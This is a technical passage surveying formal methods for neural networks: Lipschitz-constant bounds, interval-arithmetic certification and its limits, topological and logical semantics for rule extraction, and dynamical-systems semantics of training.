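For controllers and scores, a more useful measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. The certifier in Murray's tests used L to guarantee labels. Such a guarantee may be false if the estimate of L is too low, and it covers fewer inputs than it could if the estimate is too high.

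For a smooth function, L is the largest size of the derivative. A ReLU has no derivative at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. At such a corner, Clarke's generalised gradient is the set of limits that the slopes at nearby smooth points approach, together with everything between those limits. The small network has slope −1 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, so its gradient set at 0 is [−1, 1]. The largest size in this set is 1, which is the network's Lipschitz constant.

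Abbas Edalat arrived at the same set by a different route. Let O be an open interval of inputs and b an interval of slopes, such that

f(x) − f(y) lies in b · (x − y) for all x and y in O

Then b is a partial description of the derivative on O. The derivative at a point is the intersection of all such descriptions from intervals around that point. Any open interval around 0 contains inputs where the small network has slope −1 and others where it has slope 1, so b must contain [−1, 1]. For positive inputs, b can be the single slope 1. Edalat proved that this derivative equals Clarke's gradient for Lipschitz functions of finitely many variables, and Peter Hertling extended the result to infinite-dimensional spaces.

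Edalat's definition gives a map from inputs to sets of slopes that is continuous in the domain-theoretic sense, even at corners, so a program can approximate the map from approximate inputs. Where a network is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary derivative, so the same method works for both ReLU and sigmoid networks.

To keep the calculation simple, Zhou and colleagues replace each gradient set with a box and multiply the boxes layer by layer, as in the ordinary chain rule. This can lose precision. For the distance from the origin, √(x² + y²), the gradient set at the origin is a disc of radius 1, and the smallest box around it is a square. If both inputs may change by up to ε, the output can change by at most about 1.41ε, but the square gives a bound of 2ε. Interval arithmetic also treats repeated terms as independent. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0, but at x = 0 the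 chain rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

These losses disappear for smooth networks and for ReLU networks in general position. With one input, general position means that no two neurons switch between active and inactive at the same input. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a line, and general position holds if no two of these lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. In general, any k neurons may switch together only on a set with k fewer dimensions than the input space.

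Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that almost every choice of weights puts a ReLU network in general position. The small network is an exception because both of its neurons switch at 0. The chain rule is still exact there, since [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1], so general position is sufficient for exactness but not necessary. The result is also less reassuring for networks that people construct deliberately. If they subtract an edited copy of a network from the original to compare the two, every unchanged neuron in the first layer switches at the same inputs as its copy, so the combined network is not in general position.

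### Searching for the steepest region

The algorithm encloses the largest gradient size on a set of inputs between a lower and an upper bound:

1. Compute an interval for the gradient size on every box.
2. Take the largest lower end and the largest upper end as bounds on the maximum.
3. Discard every box whose upper end is below the largest lower end, because the maximum cannot be there.
4. Cut the remaining boxes in half along every input and repeat, until the bounds are close enough or the program reaches a limit on boxes or rounds.

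The network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1] has slope 1 between 0 and 0.5 and slope 0 elsewhere. Over the whole interval, each ReLU may be active or inactive, so the algorithm can only place the slope in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] and its largest absolute value between 0 and 1. Three rounds of halving the interval don't improve these bounds, because every piece on which the slope could be 1 still touches a switching point. The fourth round produces 16 pieces. On the piece from 0.125 to 0.25, the first ReLU is certainly active and the second certainly inactive, so the slope is exactly 1. Both bounds on the largest absolute slope are now 1, and the algorithm discards the ten pieces where the slope is certainly 0. The other six cover the inputs from −0.125 to 0.625, which shows where the network is most sensitive.

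Zhou and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops with correct bounds, and that its results converge to the true maximum of the gradient map as the limits on rounds and boxes increase. The proof uses compactness to reduce infinitely many inputs to finitely many boxes, much like the proof that splitting works for specifications. They also prove that the maximum is computable for any fixed input set made of finitely many boxes whose corners have rational coordinates, so a program can keep tightening its bounds as it receives better approximations of the gradient map. They report finding no earlier completeness or computability results for this problem.

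The algorithm doesn't always narrow down the Lipschitz constant, even in general position, though its upper bound is still safe to use. The problem arises at the border of the input set, where the gradient set can depend on slopes outside the input set. On [−1, 0], for example, ReLU is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But its gradient set at 0 is [0, 1], because it also depends on the slope to the right of 0, so the algorithm returns the bounds 0 and 1 however long it runs. Zhou and colleagues use this example to show that the result can change abruptly with the input set.

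### Tests against faster methods

Their program, lipDT, has a C++ version with adjustable precision and a Python version with fixed precision. The team compared it with five other tools for estimating Lipschitz constants. One test used a random network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, on a tiny box around a point where both hidden neurons switch. Another used a network that classifies digits as 1 or 7, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001.

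| Tool | Tiny box: estimate | Time | Digits: estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lipDT (C++) | 0.3227 | 8 ms | 0.3482 | 164 ms |
| lipDT (Python) | 0.3227 | 338 ms | 0.3482 | 2,389 ms |
| lipMIP | 0.0411 | 10 ms | 0.3482 | 33 ms |
| ZLip | 0.0411 | 3 ms | 0.3482 | 7 ms |
| FastLip | 0.0411 | 1 ms | 0.3482 | 1 ms |
| SeqLip | 0.2130 | 2 ms | 0.6705 | 5 ms |
| CLEVER | 0.2816 | 1,054 ms | 0.3482 | 4,309 ms |

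On the tiny box, all five rivals underestimated the constant, three of them by 87%. Those three use methods that have been proved correct, and Zhou and colleagues attribute their errors to rounding in the code. They had deliberately chosen a box that would cause problems. It is only 0.0000002 wide, less than half the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers in that region. When they enlarged the box, most of the errors shrank and eventually disappeared. On the digits, the errors of lipMIP, ZLip and FastLip were smaller than one part in ten million.

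A more natural error appeared when the researchers trained networks with one input and 3 to 3,000 hidden neurons on eleven data points. CLEVER, which estimates the constant statistically from samples, was usually about 1% too low. But at one point in the training of the largest network, it gave about 127. lipDT showed that the true value was about 2.45, so the jump was an error in CLEVER's estimate rather than an effect of training. lipDT seems most useful for checking implausible results like this one.

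Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that validated methods like theirs cannot scale. Even approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard in the worst case, and halving a box along each of its n inputs creates 2ⁿ smaller boxes, far too many for the 784 inputs of the digit classifier. lipDT gave an exact answer there only because it didn't need to split any boxes. The team puts the practical limit at about ten inputs, under favourable conditions. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with five inputs, would fit within that limit, but the team didn't test them.

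Running time grew almost linearly with depth, up to ten hidden layers, and with width, up to 1,024 neurons. The researchers kept the number of halvings fixed in the width test, so they measured the time per round but not whether wider networks need more rounds. Li's *Non-algebraic domains for system analysis* describes an extension of the method to recurrent networks, which reuse their own earlier results as inputs.

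Jordan and Dimakis had already used Clarke's gradient to analyse ReLU networks, and rewriting their tools with outward rounding might remove the errors on the tiny box. Domain theory mainly adds the proof that the method converges and an account of which kind of arithmetic keeps that proof valid.

### Rewriting a network so that intervals suffice

Scott-continuity guarantees good bounds on small enough boxes. A verifier would prefer good bounds on large ones, and these depend on how somebody has written the function. On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) a range from −0.5 to 1, although the true range is 0 to 0.5. The same function can also be written as

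h(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

Now the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the expression in brackets between −0.5 and 0.5, and both the outer ReLU and the result between 0 and 0.5. This range is exact and proves "h(x) is at most 0.5", which splitting the original version never would. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use steps of this form to build any function of one variable that consists of finitely many straight pieces and never switches between rising and falling. Interval arithmetic is then exact on every interval.

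An earlier theorem covers all continuous functions, at the price of a small error. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that for any continuous function g on a compact set and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds N(B) satisfy

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

for every box B in the set, where l and u are the smallest and largest values of g on B. In domain terms, the network's interval arithmetic is within δ of the canonical extension of g, on large boxes as well as small ones.

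The proof cuts the graph of g into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a separate network for each slice. Each network limits its own output, so interval arithmetic cannot overestimate it by more than the height of the slice. If all the values of g on a box lie well above or well below a slice, the bounds for that slice are exact. Only two slices near each end of the range can add an error, so each end is off by at most δ. The paper's example uses five slices for g(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−1, 1], which makes δ 1.6. The computed range is −2 to 1.2, and the true range is −2 to 2.

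Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and any other activation function from which one can build a rising curve that levels off at both ends. ReLU meets this condition because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. So if a robust classifier exists for some task, there is also a network whose robustness can be proved with interval arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies the same question for networks whose operations round their results.

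None of this gives engineers a practical way to build such networks. The slices need bumps on a grid that covers the whole input space, so the network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no construction can be efficient in general, even for converting a robust network into an equivalent one whose outputs interval arithmetic can bound closely. An efficient construction would give an efficient way to estimate the range of any network's outputs. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, estimating this range to within an error below 1/2 is at least as hard as any problem in NP. An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve by always answering 0.5.

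### Three points that intervals cannot fully separate

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a theorem that seems to contradict these results. It concerns a network whose output should be negative around the inputs −2 and 2 and positive around 0. Neighbouring inputs are 2 apart, so the strongest robustness one could ask for is that the sign stays correct for every change smaller than 1. The network 1 − |x| is this robust, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this level of robustness for any ReLU network.

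This is because the output must pass through zero at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, its interval bounds include that output on some interval strictly between them. The bounds here must therefore include zero on some interval inside (−1, 1), so the proof fails there even though the true output is positive throughout.

One can see why the theorems are compatible by trying to improve the network. Written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it has a lower bound of 1 − 2ε on [−ε, ε], so intervals prove robustness only for ε below 0.5. Now split |x| into two slices:

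p(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

q(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5)

The slice p is |x| capped at 0.5, and q is the remainder. For ε between 0.5 and 1, interval arithmetic gives p at most 0.5 and q at most 2ε − 1. The bound on |x| is therefore 2ε − 0.5, which is below 1 when ε is below 0.75. With n slices, the proof works for every ε below 1 − 1/(2n), so with ten slices it works for every ε below 0.95. For any given ε below 1, the proof works for some network, but no single network is enough for every such ε, because n would have to be infinite.

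Interval analysis cannot be exact on every box for any ReLU network that computes |x|, the small network's function. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not extend to networks that use absolute value as an activation function, where the range of |x| on an interval is known exactly. In their preliminary experiments, however, such networks were no easier to train or verify.

Whether interval analysis can prove robustness also depends on the network's depth. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can robustly label nine evenly spaced points with alternating labels, but no such network lets interval analysis prove all nine labels robust, even if the input changes reach only a quarter of the way to the next point. The slice p avoids this limit because it puts ReLUs inside another ReLU.

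Mirman and colleagues seem to claim too much when they present their results as an explanation of why provably robust networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem concerns changes that reach the midpoint between differently labelled inputs, and a change of 8/255 per colour value presumably stays far short of that for most photographs. If an accurate classifier is robust to such changes with some margin, the 2019 theorem guarantees that there is a network that intervals can verify. The size of such networks and the difficulty of finding them by training are more likely explanations. Progress has been slow. In 2019, Baader and colleagues gave the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 32.04%, for a network with 49.49% standard accuracy. Kaulen's networks in the 2026 competition report improve on that certified accuracy by only about three percentage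 points.

### Do better bounds remove the limits?

Linear bounds remove some of them. In the 2023 paper, Baader and colleagues show that ReLU networks with one input can represent every convex function made of finitely many straight pieces, including |x|, in a way that lets linear bounds give the exact range on every interval.

With two inputs, even the larger of two numbers is too much for any method that bounds each ReLU separately. Write it as

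max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

The function max(x, y) equals y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the best linear upper bound on the ReLU term is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other way of writing max as a ReLU network gives exact bounds on every box. This is surprising, because evaluating max at two corners of a box gives its exact range.

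Some verifiers bound several ReLUs together. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show that these verifiers can still fail to prove true bounds, even with the best possible linear constraints for each whole layer. In one example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a set of points (u, v) that does not include (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u − 1| + |v − 1|, which is at least 1 on that set. Linear constraints describe a convex set, and every convex set that contains these points also contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0. The verifier therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0. For other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, and similar limits hold for sigmoid and tanh and for constraints that span any fixed number of layers.

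Mao and colleagues also give two ways to recover exact bounds. The first is to add ReLUs that leave the function unchanged but make it easier to bound, as rewriting h did for intervals. The number of added ReLUs needed grows only polynomially. The second is to split the inputs into convex pieces, as branch and bound does. Bounding several ReLUs together then requires fewer pieces than bounding each separately.

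## Can topology say which logical rules a network has learned?

A verifier needs a specification, and in the examples so far people wrote it. Training may also lead a network to follow rules that nobody wrote, such as "if the pressure is falling, expect wind". Engineers already verify knowledge-based systems, which draw conclusions from a list of if-then rules, by checking, for example, whether two rules contradict each other. Healy and Caudell (1997), in *Acquiring Rule Sets as a Product of Learning*, pointed out that if we see networks as systems that learn rules, we have to ask the same verification questions about them. These are harder to answer for a network, because its rules may be spread over many weights and nobody has a list to check.

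Healy and Caudell described the learned rules in ordinary two-valued logic. They combined LAPART, a network designed to learn rules from binary patterns, with a second network that turns measurements into such patterns while preserving their order. A simple order-preserving code uses one digit per threshold. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the value 0.6 becomes 110 and 0.8 becomes 111, so increasing the value never changes a 1 to a 0.

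Two years later, in *A Topological Semantics for Rule Extraction with Neural Networks*, Healy (1999) proposed modeling a network that has learned a set of rules as a continuous function between two "topological systems".

### Points, properties and the relation between them

Topological systems come from Steven Vickers, one of the computer scientists who read open sets as confirmable properties. A topological system has three parts:

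- a set of points, which are the things one can observe
- a collection of properties, which one can combine with "and" (finitely many at a time) and "or" (any number at a time)
- a relation that states which points have which properties, and that respects "and" and "or"

In an ordinary topological space, a property is a set of points. In a topological system, two different properties may apply to exactly the same points. This is useful for describing learning. Even if the windy evenings in the data are exactly the cold ones, "windy" and "cold" are still different properties, and the next evening may be one but not the other.

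A continuous map between two systems consists of two functions that run in opposite directions. The first, f, sends each point of the first system to a point of the second. The other, φ, sends each property in the second system back to a property in the first. It must preserve "and" and "or", and the two functions must fit together:

f(x) has the property b exactly when x has the property φ(b)

This is the familiar definition of continuity in terms of confirmable questions.

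Suppose that a network has learned to predict the evening's weather from the morning's. The features of a morning are "dark clouds" and "falling pressure", and those of an evening are "rain" and "wind". The trained network makes these predictions:

| Morning | Predicted evening |
|---|---|
| neither feature | neither feature |
| dark clouds only | neither feature |
| falling pressure only | wind |
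| both features | rain and wind |

The function f is the table itself, and φ contains the learned rules:

φ(wind) = falling pressure

φ(rain) = dark clouds and falling pressure

The map also translates rules about evenings into rules about mornings. Suppose rain always comes with wind. Applying φ to both sides gives "dark clouds and falling pressure" implies "falling pressure", which is true of every morning. Every such rule carries over, because "rain implies wind" means that "rain and wind" is the same property as "rain", and φ preserves "and". If the network had instead learned to predict rain from dark clouds alone, the translated rule would be that dark clouds imply falling pressure. That is false for some mornings, so what the network had learned would contradict the rule about evenings. Engineers run the same kind of consistency check on knowledge-based systems.

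Some networks do not fit this model. If a network predicts rain exactly when it receives no report of dark clouds, φ(rain) would have to be "no dark clouds". Combining "dark clouds" and "falling pressure" with "and" and "or" cannot produce that property, because failing to observe a cloud is different from observing a clear sky. "Clear sky" would have to be a separate feature.

In a system like this one, with finitely many features and no rules connecting them, a map is continuous exactly when observing another feature never removes a prediction. One can check this without topology, which becomes more useful when there are infinitely many properties.

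### What LAPART lacks

LAPART consists of two linked copies of ART-1, a network that sorts binary patterns into classes. For each class, ART-1 stores the features that all patterns in that class have shared so far, which amounts to joining those features with "and". LAPART receives patterns in pairs, such as one describing a morning and one describing the evening that followed. One copy sorts the morning patterns, the other sorts the evening patterns, and the connections between them record which morning classes occur with which evening classes.

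Healy and Caudell (2007), in *Generalized Lattices Express Parallel Distributed Concept Learning*, summarise a topological analysis of this design. In the model, each copy learns a theory about its own patterns, expressed in geometric logic, the logic of confirmable statements. The network as a whole learns how to infer one theory's statements from the other's. According to the analysis, LAPART lacked most of the structure needed to learn such linked theories. Healy and Caudell write that this kind of analysis helps designers by identifying which entailments, which uses of "and" and "or", and which continuous structures a network lacks.

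Such a gap appears in the weather example if rain follows either dark clouds with falling pressure or a storm warning. φ(rain) then joins two classes of morning with "or". LAPART can connect both classes to rainy evenings, but nothing in the design described above represents "a morning of either class", so no further rule can use that as a condition. Adding a unit for it would be a natural improvement.

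The finding concerns what LAPART can represent, and a network that lacks these structures may still predict well. The method also depends on LAPART's design, which gives every class a list of shared features that one can read as a logical statement. In a network trained in the usual way, nobody knows in advance which units represent which properties, or whether any do.

### From lattices to categories

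The properties in a topological system form a lattice, in which one property either implies another or does not. Healy and Caudell later found this too limited, because one concept can be part of another in several ways. In their example, a small theory of colour contains the statement that some item has the colour c. A theory of apples contains the statements that some apples are red, some are yellow and some are green. Translating c as any of these three colours turns the statement about c into a true statement about apples. A lattice would record only that apples involve colour, whereas a category, which is a more general structure, can contain all three translations as separate arrows between the theories.

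Categories also describe how concepts combine. Healy and Caudell take three copies of a theory about a line through two points and specify which points the lines share. Gluing the copies together at those points gives a theory of triangles. A program can calculate such combinations.

Healy and Caudell describe a network, with its current weights, as another category, and ask whether the theories and their arrows can be mapped into it with their structure preserved. They derive a design principle from this. Anything that fits the theory of apples also fits the theory of colour, so every input that activates the network's representation of apples must also activate its representation of colour. They regard this as a mathematical imperative for feedback connections. That seems too strong, because the principle holds without feedback if the apple unit can only become active when the colour unit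 is active. Feedback matters if the apple unit can also become active by another route.

They also report using the theory to redesign an existing network for multispectral imaging, which combines pictures taken at several wavelengths. They write that the redesigned network produced significantly better images, but the 2007 chapter gives no figures. Without a comparison against other redesigns, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from category theory and how much from general engineering skill.

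### From a list of rules to a network

If one starts with the rules and builds the network from them, there is no need to guess what each unit stands for. A logic program is a list of rules such as this one:

falling

wind ← falling

picnic ← not wind

The arrow means "if", and the first line is a fact, a rule without conditions. The basic statements "falling", "wind" and "picnic" are called atoms, and an interpretation makes each atom true or false. The program's immediate consequence operator, T, takes an interpretation and returns a new one, in which an atom is true if the conditions of at least one of its rules were true in the old one. Starting with every atom false, repeated use of T gives:

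| Step | True atoms |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | falling, picnic |
| 2 | falling, wind, picnic |
| 3 | falling, wind |
| 4 | falling, wind |

The last interpretation is a fixed point, which means T no longer changes it. Logicians often take a program's fixed points as its meaning.

Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, show how to build a network that computes T exactly for any program with finitely many atoms. The network has an input and an output unit for each atom and a hidden unit for each rule. A hidden unit receives weight 1 from each atom that must be true and weight −1 from each atom that must be false. It becomes active if the weighted sum reaches a threshold, the number of atoms that must be true minus 0.5. For the picnic rule the threshold is −0.5, so the unit is active without wind, when the sum is 0, and inactive with wind, when the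 sum is −1. An output unit becomes active if the hidden unit for at least one of its rules is active. Feeding the outputs back as inputs applies T repeatedly, so this network settles on "falling, wind".

The hidden layer is necessary even for programs without "not". For example, a single unit cannot compute A from the rules "A if C and D" and "A if E and F". If the unit had weights c, d, e and f and threshold t, it would have to be active when only C and D are true and when only E and F are true, so c + d and e + f would both be at least t. It would have to be inactive when only C and E are true and when only D and F are true, so c + e and d + f would both be below t. Adding each pair would make c + d + e + f both at least 2t and below 2t, which is impossible.

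In the picnic program, T removes a conclusion once it has derived that there is wind. The continuous maps in the weather example cannot do this, because in that example only the presence of a feature counts as an observation. Programs with "not" need a topology in which one can also observe that an atom is false.

### Infinitely many atoms

A program can have infinitely many atoms if its rules contain variables:

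even(0)

even(n + 1) ← not even(n)

No network has a unit for every atom here, so in 1999 Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr represented a whole interpretation by a single real number. One way to do this is to write the number in base 3, with the digit 2 in the nth place if the nth atom is true and 0 if it is false. The interpretation that counts exactly the even numbers as even becomes 0.202020… in base 3, which is 3/4.

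The operator T then becomes an ordinary function on these numbers. It sets the first digit to 2, shifts the old digits one place to the right, and swaps 0 and 2 in them. Swapping every digit turns x into 1 − x, and shifting divides by 3, so

f(x) = 2/3 + (1 − x)/3 = 1 − x/3

Applying f repeatedly from 0, where every atom is false, gives 1, 2/3, 7/9, 20/27 and so on. This sequence converges to 3/4. A single unit can compute f. Each step reduces any existing error to a third of its size, so if the unit computes f only to within ε each time, the total error stays below 1.5ε.

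Other programs give more complicated functions, and whether a network can approximate them depends on whether they are continuous. A set of interpretations is open in the atomic topology if, for each interpretation in the set, one can confirm that it belongs by checking the truth values of finitely many atoms. Hitzler and colleagues prove that T is continuous in this topology exactly when, for every interpretation and every atom, finitely many of the interpretation's truth values determine whether T makes the atom true. In the program for even numbers, one truth value is enough, because even(7) depends only on even(6).

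The approximation theorem then takes three steps:

1. If two interpretations agree on the first n atoms, their numbers differ by at most 3⁻ⁿ, and if they disagree on any of those atoms, their numbers differ by at least 3⁻ⁿ. A continuous operator therefore becomes a continuous function on these numbers.
2. The numbers form the Cantor set, which is compact. It is essentially the space of infinite sequences that Escardó's program searches.
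3. Ken-ichi Funahashi proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a compact set to within any chosen error, at every point of the set.

So for every continuous operator and every ε > 0, a single network approximates the operator's output to within ε for all interpretations. If ε is at most half of 3⁻ⁿ, one can read the first n truth values from the network's output without error. Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr had already proved such a result for a narrower class of programs.

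The theorem gives no method for constructing the network, and the encoding would be impractical anyway. A 32-bit floating-point number has enough precision for about 15 atoms, and a 64-bit number for about 33.

### A simple rule that no network can approximate

Now take a program with infinitely many atoms r, q(0), q(1), q(2) and so on, and one rule:

r ← q(n)

T makes r true if q(n) is true for at least one n. If every q(n) is false, T makes r false, but checking finitely many of them cannot establish this, because a later one might be true. So T is not continuous.

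The function f also jumps at 0. With r as the first atom, the interpretation in which everything is false has the number 0, and f(0) = 0. If only q(n) is true for some very large n, the number x is almost 0, but T makes r true, so f(x) = 2/3. A network with continuous activation functions computes a continuous function, so it cannot keep its error below 1/3 for all interpretations.

Hitzler and Seda, in *A Note on the Relationships between Logic Programs and Neural Networks*, list two kinds of program with continuous operators. In the first kind, every variable in a rule's conditions also appears in its conclusion, which excludes the rule for r. The second kind is acyclic programs, whose atoms can be assigned whole-number levels so that each rule's conclusion has a higher level than its conditions. But the rule for r is acyclic too, with level 0 for every q(n) and level 1 for r, so the claim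 about acyclic programs needs a further condition, such as that only finitely many atoms share a level. Hitzler and Seda mention this condition in another context and say that it holds in practice.

In geometric logic, by contrast, the rule for r causes no difficulty, because it defines r as "q(0) or q(1) or q(2)…" and Vickers's systems allow an "or" of any length. Hitzler and Seda note that every program without "not" is continuous in a topology where only truth is observable. The program for even numbers is not continuous in that topology, because making even(6) true removes even(7) from T's output. So whether a set of rules is continuous depends on which observations are allowed. The atomic topology is the right choice for Funahashi's theorem because a network that approximates T must be right about false atoms as well as true ones.

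A weaker theorem covers programs with discontinuous operators. For these, a network can approximate T except on a set of inputs with very small measure (roughly, total length). But the Cantor set has length zero, so if inputs are measured by length, a network could be wrong on every interpretation and still satisfy the theorem. Hitzler and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsatisfactory.

### Rules that exist but are too long to read

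One can also extract rules from a network. If its inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, one can run it on every possible input and write a rule for each case in which an output is 1. The resulting logic program describes the network perfectly, but for 20 inputs it might need more than a million rules per output. The difficulty for such networks is therefore to find a list of rules short enough to be useful.

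In *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) searched the layers of several deep networks for short rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". He measured how complicated the rules were and how often they disagreed with the network. Generally, only the final layer, which chooses the label, had rules that were both simple and accurate. The conditions in those rules refer to units in the previous layer, whose behaviour had no such simple description. Odense concludes that complexity is the main difference between networks and symbolic systems. The decision diagrams of Schlüter and colleagues, which are exact but can become huge, are consistent with this.

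### What makes a network a model of a theory?

Researchers have connected networks and logic in many other ways, and often mean different things when they say that a network "encodes" a theory. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, propose a common definition, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, present again with a discussion of its philosophical difficulties. It has three ingredients:

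- An encoding map assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network, where a state consists of the values of all its neurons.
- The states that count are those the network converges to, including states that it visits again and again. For a network without feedback, they are usually its pairs of inputs and outputs.
- An aggregation function, usually union or intersection, combines the sets of interpretations for these states into a single set, M.

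The network is a neural model of a theory if M is not empty and every interpretation in M makes the theory true. A neural model is a semantic encoding of the theory if every statement that is true in every interpretation in M follows from the theory.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez give an example with two neurons, A and B. Each neuron computes 2 minus its own previous value minus 1.5 times the other's previous value. It becomes 1 if the result is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. From (0, 0), both results are 2, so the next state is (1, 1). From (1, 1), both results are −0.5, so the network returns to (0, 0). The other two states also lead to (1, 1), so the network always ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If 1 means true, 0 means false and the aggregation is union, M contains the interpretations in which A and B are both true or both false. The network is therefore a semantic encoding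 of "A if and only if B". A network that always settled on (1, 1) would be a neural model of this theory but not a semantic encoding, because A would be true in every interpretation in M but does not follow from the theory.

If the aggregation were intersection, M would be empty, because no interpretation makes A both true and false. The definition excludes this case because an empty M would satisfy every theory.

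The definition also covers ordinary specifications. For the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), let R(x) mean that the output at x is below 1.5. Each input-output pair determines whether R(x) is true for that x. The intersection over all inputs from −1 to 1 leaves a single interpretation. The network is a neural model of "R(x) for every x" exactly when it meets the running specification. The definition specifies what has to be proved, but proving it still requires a verifier.

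### Choosing the encoding map

The definition would be worthless without limits on the encoding map. A network with only one stable state would "encode" any theory that has a model, because one could map that state to the set of all the theory's models. D'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this to the philosopher John Searle's argument that the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar, if one may freely choose which states of the wall correspond to which states of the program.

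Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore require the map to come from a set of permitted maps. The simplest set uses one neuron for each atom. A more general one uses some neurons to select an atom and others to give its truth value, as with x and R(x) above. The framework doesn't fix which maps are permitted, but they suggest requiring continuity, so that a small change in the network's state leads to a small change in the interpretations.

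Continuity alone would not solve the problem. It rules out maps that jump erratically, but it allows a map that ignores the network and sends every state to the models of the chosen theory, because that map is constant and constant maps are continuous. With such a map, any network that converges would still encode any theory that has a model.

Even if each atom corresponds to a single neuron, the neuron's values can be read in more than one way. Take a unit that outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. If 1 means true, the unit computes "or". If 0 means true, its output is true exactly when both inputs are true, so it computes "and". Both readings satisfy the definition of a permitted map, and continuity does not distinguish them. People therefore have to fix the meaning of the neurons before they can ask which rules the network follows. They can usually do this for inputs and outputs,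 because they chose the data and the labels. For hidden units they would need separate evidence, for instance from experiments that change a unit's value and observe the effect.

Training a network to obey a theory doesn't settle what its units mean either. Researchers often train networks this way by adding a penalty to the loss for each rule violation. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn of "reasoning shortcuts", in which the network satisfies the theory under an interpretation nobody intended. Suppose a network sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and learns only from whether the digits differ. If it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, it still gives the right answer for every pair. The network is a neural model of the rule, so no test of the rule can expose the mistake, but checking how it reads a single labelled image would expose it.

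## Can a network that changes over time be given the kind of semantics programs have?

Odense and d'Avila Garcez read a network's meaning from the states it converges to. But training may stop long before the network converges, and people may care about what happens before then. A recurrent network also passes through a sequence of states. Since the late 2010s, Levin Hornischer, a logician at LMU Munich, has been developing a semantics for networks that change in these ways, modelled on the semantics of programs.

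### States and a rule for the next one

A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a rule T that gives the next state. If we feed the output of the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) back in as input, a state is a number x and the rule is T(x) = |x|. From −0.8 the system moves to 0.8 and stays there.

In training, the current weights do not determine the next weights, because the update also depends on the next piece of data. Hornischer therefore counts the data still to come as part of the state. If L is the learning algorithm, w the weights and d₀, d₁, d₂, … the data, the rule is:

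T(w, d₀d₁d₂…) = (L(w, d₀), d₁d₂…)

Take a network whose output is simply its only weight, w, and suppose that each piece of data is a target, 0 or 1. Gradient descent on the squared error (w − d)² with a step size of 1/4 moves the weight halfway to the target:

L(w, d) = (w + d)/2

We let w range over [0, 1). Starting from w = 0.5, the targets 1, 0, 1 produce the weights 0.75, 0.375 and 0.6875. In binary, these four weights are 0.1, 0.11, 0.011 and 0.1011. Each step inserts the latest target right after the point and shifts the old digits one place to the right, so the weight contains a complete record of the targets so far.

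### A first logic for runs

Hornischer (2019), in *Toward a Logic for Neural Networks*, starts from runs, the sequences of states that a system can pass through. Two runs count as the same behaviour if they go through the same cycles and stable states before they meet, and follow the same path afterwards. With the rule |x|, the runs from −0.8 and 0.8 are the same behaviour. One behaviour lies below another if the system can continue every instance of the first into an instance of the second.

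Hornischer proves that these behaviours form a domain if the system avoids certain patterns with infinitely many choices. One such pattern is a state from which the system can go around two cycles in any order, any number of times. This restriction is severe because the pattern arises easily when we group a network's infinitely many states into finitely many cells, as Hornischer suggests. For example, we can call the weight in the training example "low" if it is below 1/2 and "high" otherwise. A low weight can stay low, or become high and return, which gives two cycles through "low".

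To reason about behaviours, Hornischer uses HYPE, a logic by Hannes Leitgeb in which a state may leave a statement undecided. After a finite run, "not p" is true if p is false in the limit. The theorem that justifies using HYPE requires that no state be reachable both from a state with p and from a state with "not p". It also requires that if a run has left p undecided, the system can continue it to either p or "not p".

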